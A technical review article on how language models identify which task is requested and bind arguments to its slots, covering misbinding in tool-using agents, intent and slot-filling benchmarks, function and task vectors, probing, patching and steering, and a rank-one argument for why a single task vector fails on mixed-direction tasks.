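# Right task, wrong argument: how language models identify tasks and bind their parameters

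## What it means to get the task right and an argument wrong

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Most people use one by typing instructions. An instruction specifies an operation, such as translating, deleting or sending, and the values it needs, such as the language to translate into, the file to delete or the recipient of the message. *Task identification* means working out which operation the user wants. The values are called *arguments* (many papers say "parameters"), and each fills a *slot*. *Argument binding* means linking the right value to the right slot. A model can identify the task correctly and still bind an argument wrongly. It may produce a fluent translation in the wrong language, or an otherwise correct delete command that targets the live database by mistake.

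One instruction can illustrate most of the problem: "Translate this note into Portuguese, keep it under 100 words and send it to Ana Lopes." As operations with slots, it looks roughly like this:

```
translate(text = this note, target_language = Portuguese)
limit_length(text = the translation, maximum = 100, unit = words)
send(text = the translation, recipient = Ana Lopes)
```

*Misbinding* occurs when a model performs the operation the user asked for but fills a slot with the wrong value, even though the right one was available. For example, it might return a good translation in Spanish instead of the requested language, keep the text under 100 characters (about one sentence) instead of the requested limit, or send the note to Ana Lima, another of the user's contacts, instead of the intended recipient.

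*Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, defines misbinding more narrowly. A wrong answer counts only if it belongs to another object of the same class in the picture. An attribute that none of those objects has counts as a hallucination. By that standard, Ana Lima is a case of misbinding, since she is in the contacts, but Spanish is not, since nobody mentioned it. An error that meets the narrow definition is better evidence that the model confused two things that were both present. The wider definition also includes a language swap, where the wrong value presumably comes from training, so it is useful to record where a wrong value came from.

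Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, define this error for agents, which are language models that act through outside software such as an email program. A binding failure occurs when an agent calls the tool the user meant but acts on the wrong entity, such as a person, file or record. Across 60 test tasks, five models and six ways of running them, the agents never called the wrong tool. But under the methods that had no separate check on the target, they acted on the wrong entity in 24 to 26 per cent of runs. Suresh Babu and Indukuri built the tasks around confusable names and documents, so this rate doesn't show how often the error occurs in ordinary use.

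### Four failures that resemble misbinding

The plainest contrast is with doing the wrong task. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to request $30 from Daniel and an agent that calls the tool for sending money. One can test for this by ignoring the values and comparing the operations. If "request money from someone" has become "send money to someone", the task is wrong, whatever the arguments are. The result depends on how one defines the operations. If a payment app had a single "move money" tool with a slot for direction, the same mistake would be a misbinding. An experimenter can also treat "translate into Portuguese" as one operation with no language slot, so that translating into the wrong language counts as doing the wrong task. The software's list of tools defines the operations for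 tool calls, but someone has to choose how to define them for free text.

Sometimes the user never gave the argument. If the instruction had ended at "send it", there would be no recipient to bind, and the model should ask for one rather than invent it. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user asks a car's assistant to "fill up my car" without naming an amount, and the small open model Qwen3-8B asks how many litres. The benchmark's answer key treats the amount as missing, though "fill up" could mean a full tank. Models often don't ask. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, reports evidence that they tend to make up a plausible value when a required one is missing.

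A wrong argument is misbound, rather than invented, if the value that belonged in the slot can be found in or derived from what the model had in front of it. The search for that value should be generous. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, accepts as sources the user's words, earlier tool results, entitlements under a stated policy, simple arithmetic and standard conventions. She and colleagues likewise accept a rent payment of $1,700 if the user owes two months at $850, and they exempt text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. Both rules trace the value that the model used, which is the right way to catch an invention but not enough to catch a misbinding. The wrong name, Ana Lima, is in the contacts list, so we also have to check whether the right one, Ana Lopes, was available to the model.

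An instruction can also be ambiguous. "Send it to Ana" fits two people if the user's contacts include both Ana Lopes and Ana Lima, and even a full name isn't enough if there are two Ana Lopeses. Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose using the context to rule out candidates, then checking whether more than one plausible candidate is left. She and colleagues run a similar check with a second language model, and they hide the agent's proposed action from it so that it doesn't just rationalise that choice. They also separate ambiguity, a property of the wording, from underspecification, which depends on both the wording and the context. The same words can be clear for a user with one Ana in their contacts and underspecified for a user with two. If two candidates remain, the model is guessing whichever one it writes to.

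The remaining explanation is that the model lacks the ability. A model that cannot write Portuguese will fail even if it has bound the language slot correctly. To test for inability, one can shorten the task, make the value obvious, and try again. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) did this with artificial prompts that assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and end with a question about the first key's value. With 1,024 tokens of filler (a token is a word or a piece of one), the small open model Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 of 400 prompts correctly. When the prompts repeated the correct pairing at intervals up to the question, it answered 399 of 400 correctly. So the model could do the task, but had failed to retrieve the value over a distance.

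When the models answered wrongly in that experiment, they still gave one of the possible values in 65 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the distance. In the remaining cases they gave an answer that was not one of the possible values, which is closer to failing to recognise the task.

### Intent detection and slot filling

Engineers who built spoken dialogue systems distinguished the task from its arguments long before language models took over the work, and they scored the two separately. *Intent detection* chooses the operation from a fixed list. *Slot filling* labels the words that carry the arguments. *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (Weld, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with the request "find recent comedies by james cameron". The intent is to find a movie; "recent" fills the date slot, "comedies" the genre slot and "james cameron"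 the director slot. Early systems did the two separately or one after the other. Later systems learned them jointly, because the intent limits which slots make sense and the slots give clues to the intent.

The classic dataset is ATIS (1990), a collection of spoken requests about flights. *A Survey on Spoken Language Understanding* (2021) lists 21 intents and 120 slot labels in its training data. *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines the usual scores. Intent accuracy is the share of requests with the right intent. Slot F1 combines the share of predicted slots that are correct with the share of true slots that the system found. Overall accuracy is the share of requests in which the intent and every slot are right.

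Tool calls have the same structure, with a function name instead of an intent and parameter values instead of slots. *Spoken Function Calling* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scores recent models on that basis.

| Test | Intent or function name (%) | Slots or values (F1) | Everything right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, best system in Wu and colleagues | 98.5 | 96.8 | 89.3 |
| MixATIS, several requests in one sentence, best system in Wu and colleagues | 96.9 | 91.7 | 66.7 |
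| Vague requests over several turns, Qwen3-8B, in Peng and colleagues | 95.27 | 80.99 | 31.34 |

The system got 33.3 per cent of the MixATIS requests wrong in some respect, but only 3.1 per cent wrong in intent. In the remaining 30.2 per cent, about nine in ten of the failures, it got every intent right and at least one slot wrong. On ATIS, the same subtraction shows that 9.2 of the 10.7 per cent of requests that failed were of this kind. The last column alone gives the total failure rate but not this breakdown.

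Not all of these errors are misbindings. A system also loses slot F1 when it misses a slot or adds an unneeded one. The vague requests in the bottom row deliberately leave out some arguments, and the correct output contains a placeholder instead. A model that makes up a date is therefore marked wrong, as is one that copies the wrong date. A separate slot score shows that the errors are in the arguments, but the tests above are needed to tell which are misbindings.

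### The parts of a model and the methods for studying them

If a user asks for Portuguese and the model writes Spanish, the output alone cannot show whether the model lost "Portuguese" during processing or still represented it at the end but another value prevailed. Researchers examine the model's internal computation to find out which happened.

Almost all current language models are *transformers*. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-experts that a transformer splits text into tokens, turns each token into a long list of numbers (a vector), and revises those vectors through a stack of *layers*. It then uses the last layer's vector to compute a score for every token that could come next. Researchers can record the vectors after each layer to study at what depth a piece of information appears.

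The running vector at one position in the text is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so its value at any depth is the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have written, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out:

state after layer L = starting vector + sum of the outputs of layers 1 to L

The addition is what makes analysis practical, because researchers can measure one component's contribution apart from the others.

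Some of those contributions come from *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The other main component of a layer works on each position separately, so "Portuguese", near the start of the instruction, can affect the first word of the translation only if attention heads carry its information there, perhaps in several steps. Information doesn't move from later positions to earlier ones, so the model's state at "Translate" cannot contain the language named four words later.

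*In-context learning* is doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). It can work nearly as well as further training. Peng and colleagues found that, on simple text requests, Qwen3-8B got 85.70 per cent of function calls entirely correct from function descriptions in the prompt, and 87.03 per cent after extra training. Because the weights stay fixed, the activity that each prompt produces in the model must determine whether it translates or summarises. Researchers therefore look in this activity for function vectors and other representations of the task.

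A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information, such as the target language, from a model's internal activity. If it does much better than chance on new cases, the information is present. Karim and colleagues trained a probe on prompts with 256 tokens of filler for which Qwen2.5-3B had given the wrong value. The probe recovered the right value 74 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent by chance, so the right value was still present in the final layer even though the model's output was wrong.

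Similarly, a successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but it takes an intervention to show that the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues tested for use in 2021 by deleting the information a probe had identified and measuring the change in behaviour. According to the summary in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that information a probe decodes accurately is not necessarily important to the task. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes their control, which was to remove an equal number of directions at random, since deleting anything may do some damage.

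*Activation patching* is one such intervention. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the state at one layer and position with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that state was enough to produce the answer in this context. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. One could do the same with two versions of the instruction about the note, one asking for Portuguese and one for Spanish.

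Researchers need to be careful when they combine patching results into a larger account. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that changing one component at a time generally cannot reveal whether its effect would stay the same if another component changed as well. They then tested this on a well-known pair of connected heads in GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model. The effect shifted by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run. The problem was minor in that case, but it may not be in others.

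*Steering* adds a vector to the model's activity instead of swapping in a state from another run. A common method is to average the activity over each of two sets of prompts, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference, scaled up or down, while the model runs. If adding a "Portuguese minus Spanish" vector reliably changes the output language, that direction causally influences the language. Barez and colleagues caution that such vectors can fail on other tasks or models, and that they may work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. A vector that corrects the language could therefore fail to show how the model processes the word "Portuguese" without steering.

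## How a model represents which task it should do

A user can ask for a translation directly, or show the model a few translated words and let it continue the pattern. Much of the research on task identification uses input-output examples like these, called *demonstrations*. They don't name the task, so the model has to infer it. The earliest evidence is behavioural. The rest comes from studying the internals of open models, mostly small ones doing tasks with one-word answers, such as naming a country's capital.

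### Recognising a familiar task and learning a new mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, asked whether demonstrations teach a model something new or only show it which familiar task to do. They varied the labels in demonstrations from 16 classification datasets, on subjects such as sentiment, toxicity and topic, and tested three older model families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT.

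| Condition | Label after "The movie is great" | What the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | positive | the familiar task and the pairing of reviews with labels |
| Random | positive or negative, by chance | the familiar task only |
| Abstract | 1, if 1 stands for positive in that prompt | the pairing only |

In the random condition, film reviews followed by "positive" and "negative" still suggest sentiment classification. But the pairing carries no information, so a model can do well only by recognising the task and applying what it learned in training. For the abstract condition, Pan and colleagues removed all wording about the task and drew a new assignment of numbers to classes for every prompt, so the model had to work out the assignment from the pairs.

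Accuracy in the random condition stayed roughly flat from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and extra demonstrations barely changed it. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. Accuracy in the abstract condition rose with model size and the number of demonstrations. Small models mostly did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, while the largest models did much better when given 32 demonstrations. With 16 abstract-label demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as they were with correct labels. Accuracy rose less steeply on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

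Pan and colleagues call the two abilities task recognition and task learning. Task recognition is close to task identification. Task learning means learning a new mapping from inputs to labels, and it overlaps with argument binding but is not the same. A model that learns from the prompt that 1 stands for positive has linked a value to a role, just as it must link "Portuguese" to the target-language slot. But when a user writes "translate into Portuguese", the value is already stated and the model has no mapping to infer. The improvement with size therefore doesn't show that larger models bind stated arguments better. Pan and colleagues also concede that task learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern to a concept it already has, and accuracy alone can't determine whether it is.

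### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the task inside the model. A *function vector* is the summed average output of a few attention heads that makes a model perform a demonstrated task when a researcher adds it to another prompt. With antonyms as the example, the extraction goes like this:

1. Write many prompts that contain pairs such as "hot: cold" and end with a new word. Keep those for which the model ranks the right answer first. Record what each attention head outputs at the last position and average it over the prompts.
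2. Make a second set of prompts in which the answers are in random order, so that "hot" might precede "small". These no longer demonstrate any consistent task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but substitute one head's average output from step 1 for its current output. The rise in the probability of the right answer is that head's *causal indirect effect*.
4. Do this for every head, average the effects over prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of 448.
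5. Add up the average outputs of those heads on the antonym prompts. The sum is the antonym function vector.
6. Add this vector to the residual stream at the last position of an unrelated prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

If h is a head, t is the task and ā(h, t) is the head's average output from step 1, then:

```
effect(h) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, with ā(h, t) as the output of h)
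            − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

v_t = sum of ā(h, t) over the chosen heads
```

Given only the query word, without demonstrations, GPT-J answered correctly 5.5 per cent of the time, averaged over six tasks. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5 per cent, and raised Llama 2 70B from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of its existing skill the vector restores. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead raised GPT-J to only 9.5 per cent, so the choice of heads matters. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5 per cent of the time without the vector and 55.2 per cent with it.

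A function vector partly encodes the kind of answer the task needs. When Todd and colleagues converted the country-capital vector directly into scores for words, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. But encoding the likely words is not enough to make the model do the task. On antonyms, a substitute vector built to match the real vector's top 100 words got 4.8 per cent of answers right, compared with 48.2 per cent for the real one.

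One of the six tasks was translation from English to French. Adding its vector after "The word 'daily' means" changed GPT-J's continuation from "every day" to "tous les jours". The vector supplied both the operation and the target language, because Todd and colleagues had defined "English to French" as one task with no separate language parameter. A vector extracted this way can't show whether the model represents the two separately. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) examines that question for translation.

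### Instructions and demonstrations

People more often instruct a model than demonstrate a task to it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the extraction to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they instead replaced the instruction with text that doesn't describe the task: a random string of tokens to which the model assigns about the same probability as the instruction, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for a different task.

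In the best models, instruction vectors raised accuracy without demonstrations from below 20 per cent to above 50. They came mostly from different heads than demonstration vectors did. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, 7 were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the gain came from adding a larger vector.

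Instruction vectors also depend more on later training than demonstration vectors do. In the OLMo-2 family, demonstration vectors already worked in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Instruction vectors became more effective after the developers trained the model on example responses, and again after they trained it on preferences between responses.

Davidson and colleagues note that their method may have missed a common representation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found a candidate by choosing heads differently. They converted each head's output directly into words and looked for heads whose words describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some heads yield "cities" for a prompt about capitals and "opposite" for one about antonyms. On average over 17 tasks, 73 per cent of these *lexical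 task heads* were the same for instructions and demonstrations.

The criterion is loose, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words is on a list of task words in at least 10 per cent of prompts. Patching provides better evidence. Yang, Li and colleagues inserted the heads' average outputs into prompts that gave no task, and outputs from instructions had much the same effect as outputs from demonstrations. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital, did not have that effect. The heads accounted for 10 to 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task. So instructions and demonstrations share part of the mechanism, but for some tasks that part is small.

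The same method picks out heads for "Python" and "JavaScript". When Yang, Li and colleagues strengthened the Python heads by a moderate amount, the model switched from JavaScript to Python 90 per cent of the time. When they strengthened them too much, it repeated "Python". Writing a program is the task and the programming language is an argument, so a head identified as a task head may instead represent an argument's value.

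### Where in the prompt the task appears

All these methods read the model at the last position before the answer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared that position with others, mainly using *task vectors*, which Hendel and colleagues introduced in 2023. A task vector is the whole residual stream at the last position in one middle layer. Researchers use it to replace the state at the same point in a prompt without demonstrations, rather than adding it to that state.

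Each prompt was a series of questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:". In three Gemma 3 models, once a prompt had given one full example, probes could identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks it demonstrated from the state at any of these markers. The probes remained accurate on tasks that share a vocabulary, so they weren't relying only on differences in wording. For most tasks, though, only the state at the final colon, just before the answer, made the model do the task in a new prompt, while states from the other markers had almost no effect. The model therefore represents the task's identity throughout the prompt, but a form that can drive the answer appears mainly just before the answer.

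Some of these representations also cover only the next step. Li and colleagues tested prompts that require a series of different operations, such as giving an antonym for the first word and doing something else with the second. Inserting the vector from the final colon restored the first answer but not the later ones. Representations of the later steps appeared at the commas before those answers, but inserting these did not restore the whole series either. A model told to translate a note, shorten it and send it may likewise represent each operation only when it reaches it, though this extrapolates from experiments on short lists of words.

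Task vectors transferred poorly on two counting tasks. With 32 demonstrations, the models learned to count the colours or fruits in a list of three words, but the task vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of intermediate results, which a vector from one position may not be able to represent.

### Heads for the set of answers and heads for the answer

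Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the heads behind the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had separated. A model scores each possible next word by comparing its final state with a vector for that word. In sentiment classification, the vectors for "positive" and "negative" define a small region of the model's state space, the label space. A task recognition head is one whose output lies largely in that space. A task learning head pushes towards the right label and away from the wrong ones:

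```
recognition score = length of the part of the head's output in the label space

learning score = average push towards the right label over each wrong one
                 / recognition score
```

They then removed the top 3 per cent of each kind of head from Llama 3 8B and tested it on seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were labels, such as "positive" or "negative", fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 20. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10 per cent while accuracy fell by about 30, so the model still usually answered with a label but more often chose the wrong one.

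Some of this follows from the definitions, since removing the heads that write most strongly towards the label words will naturally make the model produce fewer of those words. Changing the demonstrations gives a more independent test. When Yang, Cho and Inoue scrambled the letters of the example texts, there was no mapping left to learn, and removing the learning heads made almost no difference, while removing the recognition heads still did great damage. When they swapped the familiar labels for arbitrary ones, removing the recognition heads mattered much less. Perhaps those heads work specifically with familiar label words, and other heads take over when the labels are new.

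The recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations, while the learning heads attend more to the new input. The recognition heads are in later layers than the learning heads, even though one might expect the model to settle the task before the answer.

In classification, "positive" is the model's answer and not a value that the user supplies, so picking the right label is not argument binding. A further experiment comes closer, because its prompts request a positive or negative film review of up to 30 words, and the sentiment is therefore an argument. Vectors from the learning heads improved these reviews more than vectors from the recognition heads did, whereas the recognition heads had worked better in classification. But the language model that judged the reviews gave a single score for sentiment and coherence together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was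 in sentiment.

### Other ways of choosing heads

Todd and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, instead chose heads whose output stays similar when the same relation, such as "is the opposite of", appears in different formats: English demonstrations, French or Spanish demonstrations, and multiple choice. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a *concept vector*. In four Llama and Qwen models, the two methods' top 20 heads had between zero and four in common.

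Function vectors depended heavily on the prompt format. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts, so they had almost nothing in common. To see the consequences, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B three antonym pairs, then two English-French translations, then the word "salty". Without steering, the model gave 49 per cent probability to the start of a French translation and 2 per cent to "sweet". They then steered the model by adding antonym vectors from each format.

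| Source of the antonym vector | Largest gain from the function vector | Largest gain from the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English demonstrations | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French demonstrations | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from French demonstrations made the model give an antonym, but in French. The model did the right task with the wrong argument because the vector carried the language of the prompts it came from. Concept vectors mostly avoid this problem, but their effects are usually weaker, and they do almost nothing in a prompt with no demonstrations. The heads that represent the relation most consistently differ from those that contribute most to producing the answer.

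*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes a third method, which needs no patching. It estimates what each head would output on average in ordinary text, subtracts that from the head's output on the task's prompts, and adds up the differences for the ten heads where they are largest. In Gemma-2-2B, only two or three of these heads were also among the ten that the causal method picks, and the new method's choices came from earlier layers. Neither method was reliably better. On the past-tense task, Adler and colleagues' full procedure got 93 per cent of answers right and Todd and colleagues' got 47 per cent. On the capitals task, the figures were 1 per cent and 91 per cent. In GPT-J, the two methods shared four to seven heads and did equally well. At least in Gemma-2-2B, then, quite different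 groups of heads can induce the same task, so it would be a mistake to treat any one group as *the* place where the model represents it.

Adler and colleagues also tried their capital-city vector on GPT-2 small. The model answered all 120 test queries with a capital city, but almost never the right one. It tended to name capitals from the prompts used to produce the vector. GPT-2's weakness is probably not the whole explanation, because with demonstrations the model answered 73 per cent of prompts correctly across five tasks, including capitals. The vector conveyed what kind of answer to give, but the model failed to connect that with the country in the prompt.

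### Taking the task from the wrong cue

A model can also misidentify the task itself. Yang, Li and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, then ends with "Bluesmobile", the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer is the producer, Dodge. But North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country, so that example also fits the task of naming the country, and the model answered "America". With ambiguous demonstrations like this, the heads for "producer" were less active and those for "country" more active than with clear ones. More generally, the task heads were weaker on prompts that the model got wrong, and strengthening them corrected some errors.

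Grammar can be a misleading cue as well. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied *syntactic templates*, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. They trained OLMo-2 models further on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia, and gave each kind of fact its own template. A place and its country, for instance, always appeared in one sentence pattern, and a work and its genre in another. The wording was deliberately vague, along the lines of "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", so that it would not give away the kind of fact. They then changed the words, the template or both, and measured how often the model still completed the pair correctly. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored as follows:

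| Wording of the test prompt | Usual template for that kind of fact | Template from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the usual template, reversing the meaning made almost no difference. The smaller models also scored 0.90 on these prompts. With another template, accuracy fell by more than half even when the wording was equally clear. In Shaib and colleagues' most striking example, a model still answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" But on nonsense prompts in general, the three models scored only 0.13 to 0.24 with the usual template, so grammar alone was rarely enough.

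The design also makes templates unusually important. When a sentence states only that Paris has an association with something, "France" is one of many reasonable answers, and the template is the main clue to which one is expected, so a model that relies on it is using the information it has. Ordinary instructions give more information, so Shaib and colleagues also tested OLMo-2-7B on instructions from its normal training data. On a sentiment task, it scored 0.85 with synonyms in familiar templates and 0.48 in unfamiliar ones. However, they had no direct record of which templates were familiar, so they counted a template as familiar for an example if the model had already answered correctly with the original wording. That sorting would produce a gap even if grammar played no part. GPT-4o showed a similar drop, from 0.69 to 0.36, but Shaib and colleagues call that result speculative because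 they don't know whether its training included this data. The reversed-meaning result doesn't depend on this sorting, and it is the clearest sign that a familiar sentence pattern can outweigh the meaning of the words.

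## Why one task vector cannot carry every argument

Todd and colleagues' English-to-French vector had one fixed target language. If a prompt mixes the two directions, so that English words must be translated into French and French words into English, the operation is still translation, but the target language depends on the input. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue on mathematical grounds that a single task vector generally cannot handle such a task.

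### One vector acts like one demonstration

Dong and colleagues conjecture that a task vector injected into a new prompt works like a single demonstration formed as a weighted sum of the original ones. They call this the *linear combination conjecture*. If the demonstrations were "hot → cold" and "up → down", the vector would act like one pair whose input mixes "hot" and "up" and whose output mixes "cold" and "down". The 2026 conference version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* drops "linear combination" from the conjecture's name and describes the vector as one demonstration distilled from the originals.

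They derive the conjecture in a simplified transformer, under these main assumptions:

- The task is linear regression. Each answer is y = Wx, where x is a random vector and W is a random matrix that changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to estimate W from the demonstrations.
- Attention is linear, which means that it lacks the usual step that makes attention weights positive and sum to one.
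- Inputs and outputs occupy separate halves of each vector, and the model's weights keep the halves apart. (A further theorem relaxes this.)
- Each demonstration takes up three positions, for the input, the arrow and the output. Arrow positions can also draw on later text, which they can't do in an ordinary language model.

Dong and colleagues prove that the training loss then has critical points (where its slope is zero) at which each arrow position holds a weighted sum of the demonstrations. This doesn't prove that training reaches such a point, but the small models they trained did develop weights of this form.

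The limit follows from how such a model uses demonstrations. The best single attention layer estimates W by multiplying each output by its input and adding up the products:

```
n demonstrations:   W ∝ y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + ... + yₙxₙᵀ

one task vector:    W ∝ ȳx̄ᵀ
                    where x̄ = β₁x₁ + ... + βₙxₙ
                    and   ȳ = β₁y₁ + ... + βₙyₙ
```

Each product yxᵀ is a *rank-one* matrix. It multiplies y by the dot product of x and the query, so its output is always a multiple of y. A sum of several such matrices can send different queries in different directions, but a task vector provides only one such matrix.

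A rank-one matrix can swap two nonzero vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites. Suppose that W = uvᵀ turns x into y and y into x. Everything W produces is a multiple of u, so x and y must both be multiples of u. W multiplies every multiple of u by the same number, c = v·u. Therefore y = cx and x = cy, which gives x = c²x, so c is 1 or −1 and y is either x or −x.

The letters "a" and "A" make a small example:

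```
a = (1, 0)     A = (0, 1)

Two demonstrations, a → A and A → a:

W = | 0  1 |      W·a = (0, 1) = A
    | 1  0 |      W·A = (1, 0) = a

One task vector, with weights of ½ and ½:

x̄ = (½, ½)     ȳ = (½, ½)

W = | ¼  ¼ |      W·a = (¼, ¼)
    | ¼  ¼ |      W·A = (¼, ¼)
```

The matrix swaps "a" and "A" with both demonstrations, but with the blended one it returns an equal mixture of the two letters for either input. Putting all the weight on "a → A" would make the matrix map "a" to "A" correctly, but it would then map "A" to zero.

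### The test on a language model

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with *bijection tasks*. In these tasks, every item has exactly one partner and the prompt mixes both directions, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". The table shows the percentage of correct answers with ten demonstrations in the prompt and with a task vector in place of the demonstrations.

| Pair | Forward: demonstrations / vector | Backward: demonstrations / vector | Mixed: demonstrations / vector |
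|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English and French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| English and Italian | 84 / 78 | 82 / 74 | 70 / 47 |
| English and Spanish | 92 / 88 | 89 / 75 | 64 / 43 |
| Present and gerund | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Present and past | 98 / 91 | 99 / 96 | 52 / 33 |
| Present and past perfect | 82 / 82 | 94 / 65 | 55 / 33 |
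| Singular and plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |

Letter case is the clearest comparison because the model makes no mistakes on it when it sees the demonstrations. With the vector, it can still give the right letter, but it gets the case right only about half the time. This is close to misbinding, because the model keeps the letter it was given but fills the slot for case wrongly. On French and the past tense, the model does badly even with demonstrations, so the vector explains only part of the failure there.

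The vector did well on two mixed tasks. It scored 98 per cent on copying letters, against 100 for demonstrations, and 73 per cent on antonyms, against 83. Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the two exceptions in the proof, identical vectors and opposite vectors. That fits copying, but a model probably does not represent "happy" as the exact negative of "sad". A simpler explanation is that "give the opposite" is the same instruction in both directions, so the vector does not have to change with the input.

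The theory also can't be a literal description of Llama-7B. If every output is a multiple of one vector, at most two words can ever come out on top, one for positive multiples and one for negative. Capitalising the alphabet takes 26 different answers, yet the task vector manages it 91 per cent of the time. The letter must reach the output by another route, probably the residual stream, which still contains the query. And if the query itself is added to the output, a rank-one matrix is enough to swap the case in the example above:

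```
| 1  0 |     | −1   1 |     | 0  1 |
| 0  1 |  +  |  1  −1 |  =  | 1  0 |
 (query)     (rank one)      (swap)
```

So the proof doesn't rule out a vector that swaps letter case in a real transformer. The evidence that ordinary task vectors fail to do this comes from the accuracy figures.

If one vector acts like one demonstration, adding more vectors should help, so Dong and colleagues injected a separate one at every arrow in prompts with one to four demonstrations. On bijection tasks in Llama-13B, this beat a single vector by only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Adding ordinary demonstrations helped much more, raising the single vector's score from 51 per cent with none to 70 per cent with four. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) examined a wider range of tasks, 3,096 in all with 30 input-output pairs each, and found signs that models spread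 knowledge of a task over several vectors.

### Vectors that depend on the query

Another response is to compute the vector from the query as well as the demonstrations. *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that generates a new vector for each query. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, use a simpler rule. They run 256 unlabelled queries through the model with and without demonstrations, and fit a matrix M that predicts the difference in the final layer's state. For a new query with state h, they add Mh.

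Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an identity that holds exactly for every attention head:

```
u = w·u′ + b

u  = the head's output when the prompt contains demonstrations
u′ = the output it would have if it ignored them
w  = the share of its attention that falls outside the demonstrations
b  = what it retrieves from the demonstrations
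```

They average w and b over sample prompts and apply the averages to new queries without demonstrations. The averages stay fixed, but their effect changes with the query because w multiplies u′.

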